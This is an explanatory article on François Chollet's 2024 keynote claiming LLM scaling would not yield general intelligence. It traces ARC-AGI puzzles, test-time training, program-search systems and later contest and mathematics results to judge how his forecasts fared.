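# François Chollet's AGI-24 keynote and its prediction of a program-synthesis route to AI progress

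## The talk, the benchmark behind it and what it predicted

In August 2024 the AI researcher François Chollet told a conference in Seattle that scaling up large language models would not make them generally intelligent. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Chollet wanted researchers to combine such networks with program synthesis, an older branch of computer science in which a machine searches combinations of operations for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. Four months later a new OpenAI model, o3, scored far higher than any earlier LLM on the puzzle benchmark Chollet had used to make his case. How much of his argument still holds depends a good deal on exactly what he claimed.

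Chollet created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and was a senior staff engineer at Google when he gave the talk. He has since co-founded Ndea, an AI company. He is also a co-founder of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

Chollet gave his keynote at the 17th AGI Conference (AGI-24), an annual research meeting on artificial general intelligence (AGI), held from 13 to 16 August 2024 at the University of Washington. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* lists the talk for 9 a.m. on 15 August, under the title "General intelligence: Define It, Measure It, Build It". The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a media partner of the conference, released the 46-minute recording on 12 October under a new title, *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction* (2024).

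MLST's *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024) is a separate recording, an interview of more than two and a half hours that MLST released on 6 November. It covers much of the same ground as the keynote before moving on to language, consciousness and AI safety. The two are easy to confuse because MLST opened the film of the keynote with a clip from the interview. MLST's description of the interview attributes to Chollet the view that current LLMs have "near-zero intelligence". On stage in Seattle he was more cautious, saying that their benchmark scores implied an intelligence above zero, unless the models had earned those scores by memorising patterns.

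### How ARC-AGI works

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a set of puzzles that Chollet published in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. In the paper, he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how well it performs any particular task. The puzzles therefore test fluid intelligence, the ability to work out how to solve a new kind of problem instead of applying a stored skill.

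Each task is a puzzle made of pairs of coloured grids. It has two to ten example pairs, typically three, and usually one test grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns. ARC Prize distributes the tasks as files of numbers, with one number for each of the ten colours. The test-taker infers the rule that links the input and output in the examples, then fills in the output for the test grid cell by cell, and gets two attempts.

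The small public task 007bbfb7 shows the format. The grids below show two of its example pairs, which the dataset *arc agi mini docs geom only* reproduces, and a test grid of the same kind. Dots are black cells and digits are coloured ones.

```
Example 1 input      Example 2 input      Test input
. 7 7                6 6 .                7 . 7
7 7 7                6 . .                7 . 7
. 7 7                . 6 6                7 7 .

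Example 1 output     Example 2 output     Test output
. . . . 7 7 . 7 7    6 6 . 6 6 . . . .    ?
. . . 7 7 7 7 7 7    6 . . 6 . . . . .
. . . . 7 7 . 7 7    . 6 6 . 6 6 . . .
. 7 7 . 7 7 . 7 7    6 6 . . . . . . .
7 7 7 7 7 7 7 7 7    6 . . . . . . . .
. 7 7 . 7 7 . 7 7    . 6 6 . . . . . .
. . . . 7 7 . 7 7    . . . 6 6 . 6 6 .
. . . 7 7 7 7 7 7    . . . 6 . . 6 . .
. . . . 7 7 . 7 7    . . . . 6 6 . 6 6
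```

Ciro Santilli, in his notes on this task, narrows down the rule in steps. The output is three times as wide and three times as tall as the input, which suggests a three-by-three arrangement of blocks. Every block is either entirely black or a copy of the whole input. A block is a copy if the matching cell in the input is coloured, and black if that cell is black. In the answer to the test grid, copies fill the left and right blocks of the top two rows and the left and middle blocks of the bottom row.

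A program for this rule would take only a few lines of Python, as is typical of the tasks. This simplicity matters to Chollet's argument because a task's difficulty is supposed to come from its novelty. He meant each task to follow a rule found nowhere else in the set or online, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Two or three examples are also far too few for a neural network to learn the rule by ordinary statistical training.

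The design has not fully achieved this. Two months before the keynote, Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that some tasks were redundant and that others might resemble material on the internet. He also conceded that a developer could beat the benchmark by generating millions of similar puzzles and training on them, since some would overlap with the hidden ones.

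A solver needs "core knowledge", the basic grasp of the world that Chollet credits to any four-year-old. In the keynote he listed four parts: objects, elementary geometry and topology, numbers, and agents (the idea that some things pursue goals). Knowing English or any school subject gives no advantage. What counts as core knowledge is somewhat unclear. Patel objected that people may recognise a shape bouncing off a wall because they have played arcade games, and Chollet replied that he would count bouncing as core knowledge too. Patel also wondered whether LLMs failed only because they received a picture as a string of digits. Chollet thought not. He said an LLM fine-tuned (trained further) on some of the tasks could solve small variations of them, so it had no real trouble reading the grids.

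All the figures in the talk refer to the 2019 puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the coloured grids but requires longer reasoning, with rules that interact or apply differently depending on context (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal, and scores players on how few actions they need compared with people (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the 2025 contest, calls ARC-AGI-3 the first major change of format since 2019.

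### The scores in August 2024

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a contest on the benchmark with more than $1 million in prizes. They reserved $500,000 for the first team to solve 85% of the tasks. Contestants had to submit a self-contained program, which got 12 hours on a fixed machine to attempt 100 hidden tasks, or about seven minutes per task.

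Those conditions shut out the leading commercial LLMs, which run only on their owners' servers. For them the organisers kept a separate semi-private set: unpublished tasks that they send to commercial models through the models' remote interfaces. In Seattle, Chollet gave this account of where things stood:

| Who or what | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Most LLMs (semi-private set) | 5–9% |
| Claude 3.5, from Anthropic (semi-private set) | 21% |
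| Best systems of any kind | about 40% |
| All entries to a 2020 contest, pooled | about 50% |
| Threshold for the main prize | 85% |
| Two human testers | 97–98% each |

Chollet used the pooled figure to argue that even crude program search, given more computing power, should solve at least half the tasks and greatly outperform the LLMs. This was an inference, because the pooled figure counts every task that at least one entry solved, and no single program came close to 50% in 2020. The winner solved about 20%, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

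The human figure also rests on little evidence, since it comes from two people, who between them solved every task. Chollet had given Patel a lower figure of about 85% for average people, based on a test of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, though Patel doubted that these workers were typical of people in general. Still, Claude's 21% was far below both figures.

### Three forecasts and a diagnosis

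The keynote contains four claims that later events could bear out or contradict:

1. Scaling up the current approach will not produce models that build new solutions on the fly.
2. Progress towards AGI requires a merger of discrete program search with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.
3. An LLM's success at a task depends on how familiar the task is and not at all on how complex it is.
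4. The next breakthrough will probably come from an outsider, while the big labs are busy training larger LLMs.

Claim 3 is a diagnosis of the models that existed in 2024, and Chollet offered it as a hypothesis. Anyone could test it immediately by giving a model an easy problem of an unusual kind. The other three claims are forecasts with no dates or numerical probabilities. Someone could disprove such a forecast by doing what it rules out, but the passage of time alone cannot settle it.

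Claim 1 also depends on what counts as "the current approach". In the talk, Chollet described LLMs as curves that gradient descent (step-by-step adjustment to reduce error) fits to a dataset, built on the same transformer architecture for more than five years. ARC Prize's *2024 University Tour* (2024), a publicity page for a series of campus events, has a written version of the claim: "No amount of scale will allow transformers alone" to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Two qualifications in this version became important when o3 arrived. The word "alone" allows for a transformer with something added to it, and "efficiently" allows for a system that succeeds at enormous cost.

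Claim 4 is even looser. Chollet called it a bet and did not say what would count as a breakthrough or who would count as an outsider.

The talk's predictions had no deadlines, but in June Patel had asked Chollet whether the biggest LLM of the following year might reach 80% on ARC. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but did not rule it out, and he said he would want to know how the model had done it. He agreed that AGI might "quite possibly" be on track if an LLM reached that score without training on material that anticipated the test. More broadly, he said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the spot to a truly new task. In the same conversation, he predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years.

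### What he had said about test-time training

In Seattle, Chollet called for systems that could adapt to situations nobody had prepared them for. He did not mention test-time training, a technique in which a model updates its weights (the network's adjustable numbers) using a task's examples before it answers. This is surprising because he had discussed the technique at length in June.

The subject came up when Patel pointed out that the researcher Jack Cole had scored 35% on ARC with a language model of only 240 million parameters, which was small for the time. Chollet gave two reasons for the result. First, Cole had trained the model on millions of generated ARC-like puzzles, which Chollet thought unimpressive compared with a child seeing such a puzzle for the first time. Second, Cole fine-tuned a copy of the model on each test task. "That's really what's unlocking performance," Chollet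 said; without it, the score fell to 1 or 2%. In his account, an ordinary LLM is frozen when it answers, and Cole had found a way to let the model learn during the test.

Chollet classified this as a form of program synthesis. He argued that a trained LLM holds millions of small reusable building blocks, and that fine-tuning on a task assembles some of them into a pattern that fits. Conventional program search works with perhaps 100 or 200 basic operations but combines them at great depth. He saw the two methods as opposite ends of one spectrum and expected the best results somewhere in between. The classification is defensible, but it makes claim 2 much harder to refute. If any recombination of learned parts during a task counts as program synthesis, many systems with no explicit search over programs would confirm the forecast.

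Patel also put to Chollet the view of friends who expected AGI within a couple of years. They agreed that scale was not enough, but thought developers could add the missing deliberate reasoning fairly easily, by using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to favour chains of reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Chollet answered that this was an empirical question, but his intuition was that the reasoning system was "the very hard and unobvious part" and scaling up the memory was the easy part. So before the keynote, both sides already accepted that models needed some further process at test time, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to build.

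Test-time training did well in the following months, reaching 53.5% on the hidden tasks in the 2024 contest, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Machine Learning Street Talk's November interview with Chollet has a chapter of about five minutes on strategies for it. He discussed it again in December in another interview for the show, *ARC reflections*, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. He already knew o3's score by then, so his remarks there cannot count as predictions.

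## Why the talk held that larger language models would not become intelligent

Chollet spent much of the keynote arguing that larger language models would not become intelligent. He held that skill at tasks is not intelligence, that LLMs get their skill by storing and reusing solutions, and that correcting their mistakes one at a time will never produce a system that can cope with the unexpected. One can accept the distinction between skill and intelligence and still reject his other claims.

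### Skill and intelligence

In Metacast's transcript of the talk, Chollet begins with the excitement of early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and many people expected it to replace lawyers and programmers. Much of that expectation was based on exam results, on the reasoning that a model that passed the bar exam could practise law. Chollet objects that examiners write for people and assume that candidates have not already seen the questions and answers. An LLM trained on much of the internet may well have seen them.

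He then contrasted two aims for AI, which he attributed to two of the field's founders. Marvin Minsky's was to build machines that perform tasks for which people need intelligence. John McCarthy's, which Chollet said he was paraphrasing, was to build machines that handle problems nobody has prepared them for. Chollet sided with McCarthy. He compared skill to a road network, which connects places chosen in advance, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect any two places when the need arises. He therefore considered it "a category error" to call a trained program intelligent, because doing so confuses a process with its output.

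*On the Measure of Intelligence* turns this idea into a formula, which looks like this without its weights and sums:

```
                                generalisation difficulty
intelligence  =  average of    ---------------------------
                                  priors + experience
```

The average covers tasks that the system has learned to a set standard. Generalisation difficulty is how far a task's solution goes beyond one that only fits the training examples. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has taken in since. Chollet defined these quantities using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute that length, so the formula defines intelligence but gives no way to score it. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute that limits priors to core knowledge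 and provides few examples.

Because the definition puts experience in the denominator, a model trained on trillions of words will tend to score badly even if it can then do almost anything. No list of achievements could refute such a definition. But an employer who wants a contract drafted has no reason to care how much text the model was trained on. The definition also does not predict what a larger model will be unable to do, so the forecast needs a further claim about how LLMs work.

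### The case that LLMs reuse stored solutions

According to Chollet, an LLM holds many memorised programs, or templates for solving particular kinds of problem, and applies a suitable one to each question. Without a suitable template, it cannot reason from first principles as a person would, even on a very simple problem. He still held this view after OpenAI announced o3. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, quotes his later description of LLMs as "a repository of vector programs".

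Some of Chollet's evidence came from altered trick questions. When users asked early ChatGPT whether ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers was heavier, it answered that they weighed the same, which is correct for the version common online, with one kilo of each. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. LLMs gave the same answer to altered versions in which it was wrong. Chollet said that developers had since patched both examples, but he cited a July 2024 paper that examined failures of this type in the newest models, including Claude 3.5.

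His cipher example is more telling, although he seems to have got a detail backwards. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Chollet said that LLMs could decode common shifts, such as three and five, but not a shift of 13, and so had not learned the algorithm. He also recommended *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), in which McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13 than with a rare shift such as two. A shift of 13 is familiar because internet forums have long used it to hide spoilers. His main point still holds, since accuracy depended on how common a shift was. In a cleaner demonstration from the paper, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

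Chollet said that another result, the "reversal curse", surprised even him, a sceptic. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that a fictitious composer wrote a certain piece. The models could not then supply A when given B. In a test on real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The result is narrower than Chollet made it sound, because the models could reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt, but not when they had to recall it from their weights.

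In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested LLMs on problems that take many small steps, such as multiplying long numbers and solving logic-grid puzzles. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and almost no five-digit ones. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of a calculation to pieces they had seen in training, which fits Chollet's account. But the drop in accuracy on longer numbers fits poorly with his stronger hypothesis that complexity makes no difference. He could answer that long multiplications are also rarer in the training data, and the experiment does not fully separate the effect of complexity from that of rarity.

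All these results describe models from 2024 or earlier. In October 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text) before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* reports that o1 did far better than earlier models on rare variants of common tasks, though it still did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text than when it was an unlikely one.

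ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent test of whether a model can solve problems without a memorized template. At its launch in March 2026, Chollet said that models were "lost" in its games because they relied on "memorization and retrieval", according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and recorded them in a shorthand it had devised. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A system that could only retrieve stored solutions should not have been able to do this.

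### Why patching would not add up

Chollet accepted that developers had probably already fixed many of the failures on his slides. He estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 people worked full time producing annotated data for LLMs. In his view, each fix covered only one query, and changing the names or wording would bring the error back.

He described a ladder of abstraction to show how far this was from intelligence, using addition as his example. The Python sketch below follows his account.

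```
# 1. Memorised fact: no input, one answer
def two_plus_two():
    return 4

# 2. Organised knowledge: an estimate from known sums
def two_plus(x):
    return estimate_from_nearby(known_sums, x)

# 3. General model: correct for any two whole numbers
def add(x, y):
    while y:
        x, y = x ^ y, (x & y) << 1
    return x

# 4. Intelligence: builds a new model from examples
def find_model(examples):
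    ...
```

The second function is accurate for sums close to its examples but makes mistakes on sums further away. The third adds two numbers in binary, carrying digits until there is nothing left to carry, and is always correct. The fourth would write functions like `add` by itself when given a new problem. At the highest level, which Chollet called AGI, a system does this with as little experience as possible.

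Chollet placed LLMs between the second and third rungs. He said that fixing all their known faults would raise them to the third, but that building models on the fly would require "brand new directions".

The ladder shows why a thousand corrected sums are not the same as `add`, but it does not rule out learning `add` from many corrections. A general rule can be the most compact way to fit a large set of examples, and when it is, training may find it. The improvement of o1 on rare task variants suggests that something like this happened once developers used reinforcement learning to reward successful reasoning.

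Chollet himself raised a version of this objection. He said the LLMs' ARC-AGI scores might reflect "a kernel of reasoning", which developers could scale up to AGI. If the scores instead came from memorised patterns, he said, developers would have to keep patching the models forever. He proposed no experiment to distinguish the two explanations. In January 2026, he and his co-authors wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that reasoning systems had "demonstrated non-zero fluid intelligence". Unlike the models he had discussed in Seattle, these systems reason at length before answering, but developers had built them on top of LLMs.

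Patel's suggestion that LLMs scored low because they received the grids as digits has since gained some support. In *ARC-AGI Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Hu and colleagues treated the tasks as pictures and trained a small image model from scratch on ARC data. It solved 60.4% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, well above the LLM scores Chollet had quoted. The model also used test-time training, so the picture format does not account for the whole gain. Text input may have lowered the 2024 models' scores, but it did not set a fixed limit on LLM performance. ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 the grids as arrays of numbers in 2025, and the best LLMs now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

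### Two meanings of "scaling"

Chollet's argument in Seattle seems to have been mainly about scaling in the sense of training a larger network on more text and having it answer directly, since he described LLMs as fitted curves. Scaling can also mean improving LLMs by any method that uses more computing power, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

The evidence favours his claim in that sense. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model at the time, was close to a direct test. It scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, a report on a talk he gave that year. Claude 3.5 had scored about twice as high on ARC-AGI-1 by the time of the keynote. Chollet (2025) concluded in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of another talk, that large-scale pretraining "has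 plateaued on true generalization".

Still, requiring an immediate answer is a harsh test. Few people could complete a large grid without stopping to think, and a model that answers directly has little room for intermediate work. GPT-4.5's result shows that more pretraining did not remove the need for that work, but not how much pretraining contributed to the later reasoning models' performance.

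A more recent result complicates the distinction. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning effort set to "none". Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness (the software that feeds a model its observations and carries out its actions) and 96.7% with one that preserved more of its earlier work between requests. But a game lasts many turns, and Astra could carry notes from one to the next, so this was not a test of answering in one go. Its training had also gone beyond predicting text.

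If scaling includes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, ARC-AGI results no longer support the talk's forecast. LLMs improved in these ways have reached 95.8% even on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize.

Surveys of expert opinion can fail to separate the two meanings. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of these, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The wording does not make clear whether current approaches included reasoning models, which were already in use when the AAAI published the figure in March 2025. The figure may therefore support Chollet less strongly than it seems to.

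### Reasoning within known fields, and the test of mathematics

By January 2026 Chollet was defending a milder version of the familiarity hypothesis. In *ARC Prize 2025*, he and his co-authors argue that AI can reliably automate a type of task provided that the training data covers the field well enough and there is a way to check the answers. They write that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way. They say mathematics meets both conditions, and cite AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

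They also found signs that models knew about ARC itself. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning model, they noticed that the model called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta in its reasoning. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They inferred that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material, though knowing the colour code is far from knowing the answers. They call this a new form of overfitting, in which models score better on a benchmark because it is close to their training data. This can happen even if a reasoning model has never seen the hidden tasks, as long as they are similar enough to public ones. They could not tell how much this had raised scores, or whether any developer had done it deliberately.

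Research mathematics is a harder test of the hypothesis, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that does not yet exist. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to answer ten research-level questions using AI models. Mathematicians had chosen questions that were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying degrees of autonomy, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

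In May an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI announced ten more advances in August, which the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers called extraordinarily impressive. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that he also pointed out that the famous AI results so far were counterexamples rather than theorems. One object that breaks a rule is enough for a counterexample, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

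That objection became much weaker on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers.

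Some critics doubt that the proof shows much about AI's abilities. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work over several months, and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. Some of the crucial ideas may have been Alpöge's, but he can hardly have supplied the detail of 17 million lines himself. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that such proofs give people no understanding. Their objection concerns the purpose of mathematics and has no bearing on whether Claude was fetching a template.

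Chollet set out his two conditions before any of these 2026 results, and mathematics meets both because it has a vast literature and automatic checkers. But the conditions amount to a much weaker claim than the one he made in Seattle. There he said that a model had to be familiar with the task, whereas the weaker claim requires only familiarity with the field, which a human mathematician also needs. As late as March 2026, he told Fast Company Middle East that models had "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time". Even if every step of the Riemann proof came from existing mathematics, putting the steps together was recombination on an enormous scale. His claim therefore looks wrong for fields where a machine can check the work, though the proofs offer little evidence about other fields.

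## The proposed route: deep learning that guides a search over programs

In the keynote, Chollet proposed keeping neural networks but giving them a narrower role inside a larger system. He divided the system's work according to two kinds of abstraction.

Value-centric abstraction generalises by continuous similarity. A system places things in a space where distance measures how alike they are, then treats a new thing like its neighbours. People recognise a dog of an unfamiliar breed this way, and Chollet traced perception, intuition and pattern recognition to it. Program-centric abstraction generalises by finding the same discrete structure in different procedures. A programmer does this when they notice that a routine for ranking runners by time differs in only one part from one for ranking houses by price. Similarity is a poor guide here, because a program with one wrong step can give a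 completely wrong answer.

Chollet thought transformers were excellent at value-centric abstraction but badly suited to program-centric abstraction. A transformer represents tokens as points in a continuous space, and gradient descent fits a smooth function to them. He pointed out that such models have a lot of trouble learning to sort a list or add digits, which a program can do in a few lines of code. He said people use both kinds of abstraction together. A chess player uses intuition to pick out a few promising moves, then calculates only those step by step.

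### Program search and its explosion

Program search starts from a list of basic operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring an object. Researchers call such a list a domain-specific language. The machine combines operations into candidate programs, runs each one on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs. If a program gets every example right, the machine runs it on the test input. With suitable operations, the puzzle 007bbfb7 described earlier has a solution only three operations long:

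```
def candidate(grid):
    a = tile(grid, 3)         # nine copies of the grid, three by three
    b = enlarge(grid, 3)      # every cell becomes a 3x3 block
    return keep_where(a, b)   # keep a's colours only where b is coloured

if all(candidate(x) == y for x, y in examples):
    answer = candidate(test_input)
```

Two or three examples can be enough for this method, since they only have to rule out wrong programs. But a program can reproduce every example and still fail on the test grid, as Nguyen and Trinh point out in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026).

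The main obstacle is the number of candidates. With 100 operations, each step multiplies the number of possible programs by 100, so there are 10,000 programs of two steps and 10 billion of five. If a neural network uses the puzzle to pick the five most promising operations at each step, only 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 five-step programs remain, which a computer can check quickly.

The search's success depends on how well the network guesses. If the five operations it keeps at each step include the right one 90% of the time, the correct program remains after all five steps in about 59% of searches. At 80%, it remains in about a third. Chollet's proposal assumes that choosing promising operations is a matter of intuition, and therefore something deep learning does well.

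### Two ways to combine the methods

In the keynote, Chollet suggested putting neural networks inside programs to handle the parts that are hard to write as rules. For example, a program might call a network to find the objects in a photograph, then count and sort them exactly. He also suggested using networks to guide the search for programs. Work on ARC has mostly focused on guiding the search, probably because the grids are already made of discrete symbols and leave less for a perception network to do.

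Chollet cited two systems as early examples. In *Hypothesis Search* (2023), Wang and colleagues had an LLM write several guesses at a puzzle's rule in plain English and then turn them into Python programs, which they tested on the examples. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write thousands of Python programs for each task. A checker ran them all, and GPT-4o then tried to repair the most promising programs that failed. Chollet credited this pipeline with 42% on the public leaderboard, where entrants could use commercial models over the internet.

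In both systems, the LLM writes whole programs in a general-purpose language and the search consists largely of prompting it repeatedly, which doesn't quite match the idea of a network pruning a tree of operations. In *ARC Prize 2024* (2025), their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used a specialised network to choose each branch of a program search, though they expected it to work well. They did credit Simon Ouellette with using an LLM to guide a search within a domain-specific language.

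The same report estimates that Greenblatt's approach would need to generate, test and repair about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. At comparable computing budgets, program search guided by deep learning had not clearly beaten blind search, and both scored in the 40% range. At the end of 2024, the evidence that neural guidance solved the combinatorial explosion was therefore weak.

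### 2024: training on the test task

The best score on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. MindsAI, led by Jack Cole, held both scores but could not win a prize because it did not publish its code. The ARChitects won first prize with 53.5%. Both teams relied on test-time training.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, describe a version of the method that works like this:

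1. Take the task's example pairs and hide the output of one. The remaining pairs become the examples in a small practice puzzle, and the hidden output becomes its answer. Repeat for the other pairs.
2. Make more practice puzzles by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids, up to a limit of 250.
3. Use gradient descent to adjust a small add-on set of weights, so that the model gets better at the practice puzzles.
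4. Have the adjusted model predict the real test output from several flipped and rotated versions of the task, and take a vote to choose the two answers to submit.
5. Start again with a fresh add-on for the next task.

Test-time training raised accuracy up to sixfold over the same model without it. With it, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 53.0% of the public validation tasks. On a sample of 80 tasks, leaving out the flips, rotations and recolouring reduced the number solved by 16, more than half the total. Sharing one add-on across all tasks, instead of learning a new one for each, reduced it by seven. Larger models did better before test-time training, but afterwards a model with 1 billion parameters did as well as one with 3 billion, which supports Chollet's view that adaptation can matter more than size.

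Chollet and colleagues wrote that no LLM predicting answers directly with frozen weights had scored above 11%, but their own table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% on the semi-private tasks. The 21% Chollet quoted in Seattle matches the model's score on the public tasks. The gap between frozen and adapted models was still large.

A test-time-trained model of this kind predicts the output grid directly, without writing a program. Researchers call this transduction, and they call finding a program and then running it induction. The two approaches solve noticeably different tasks. Wen-Ding Li and colleagues, who won the contest's first paper prize, trained the same type of network on the same problems in both ways. The model that wrote programs did better at exact calculation and at combining several concepts, while the model that predicted grids directly did better at fuzzier, perceptual rules.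 This is close to what one would expect from Chollet's two kinds of abstraction.

Combining the approaches also raised scores. Akyürek and colleagues reached 61.9% on the public tasks by adding program synthesis to their model. That December, ARC Prize reported that a large pool of low-compute contest entries could reach 81%.

Chollet and his co-authors drew the stronger conclusion that only a combination could compete for the top score, and they counted the ARChitects' entry as one. But in Nguyen and Trinh's account, the entry's model output grids as text, was trained again on each task, and searched among possible answers, keeping those to which it gave a high enough probability. It therefore searched over answers rather than programs. The best openly published system of 2024 thus confirmed the need to adapt at test time, but not the need for discrete programs.

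### 2025: refinement loops

ARC-AGI-2 replaced the original puzzles in the 2025 contest, and scores fell sharply. The winning team, NVARC, reached 24.03% at about $0.20 per task. Its system extended the ARChitects' 2024 system, using a network of at most 4 billion parameters trained on 3.26 million generated or altered examples and then again on each test task. *ARC Prize 2025* credits test-time training for the winning scores in both years. Second and third place also went to neural systems, so systems that write explicit programs again lost on the contest's limited hardware.

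They did better where entrants could pay for commercial models. Eric Pang combined an LLM with an evolutionary search over Python programs, which kept the better candidates and used the LLM to improve them. His system also saved useful programs in a library for later tasks to build on. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), Pang scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Among that year's systems, SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, came especially close to the merger Chollet had asked for. It trained an LLM on the records of its own program searches, so that each round of search improved the model guiding the next. SOAR solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks.

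The company Poetiq built software that uses a commercial model to write, run and correct code for each task. The software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. By late December, it had reached 75% on the public tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

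Chollet and his co-authors called these systems "refinement loops", meaning processes that repeatedly improve a candidate solution to one task using feedback. They applied the name much more widely, including to test-time training, where they treated the network's weights as the program, and to Jeremy Berman's search over English instructions, which no interpreter can run exactly. They also included the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of only 7 million parameters that revises its answer up to 16 times and solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The category is useful for showing what these systems have in common, but it also makes the year look better for program synthesis than the contest results alone would suggest.

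### 2026: agents that write and test programs

In the 2026 contest, four teams passed the 85% threshold on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. Tufa Labs, an AI research company, came second and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, ahead of Chen.

Faisal attributes the year's progress to both symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. The winning scores don't show how much each contributed, but other entrants have published detailed accounts of systems that ran under the same conditions, with four modest graphics processors, 12 hours and no internet.

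*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It runs several copies of an open LLM, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as independent agents. Each agent writes and tests programs in its own workspace, and a further stage inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers. Nguyen and Trinh ran the same LLM with a tool for checking programs, and also measured how NVARC's system performed after further training on real ARC tasks.

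Case and Danger's AlexNot, by contrast, has no neural network. As they explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, it uses an evolutionary search guided by hand-written pattern detectors to find programs that describe the examples as compactly as possible. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC's system.

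| System on the 2026 contest hardware | How it approaches a task | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, released version | Test-time training, then direct prediction | 28.96% (average) |
| NVARC with AlexNot | The same, plus symbolic program search | 31.53% |
| NVARC, trained further on real tasks | Test-time training, then direct prediction | 33.06% (average) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Nguyen and Trinh | Long reasoning, with a program check after each answer | 44.03% |
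| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Nguyen and Trinh | Long reasoning, with a tool for checking programs | 56.67% |
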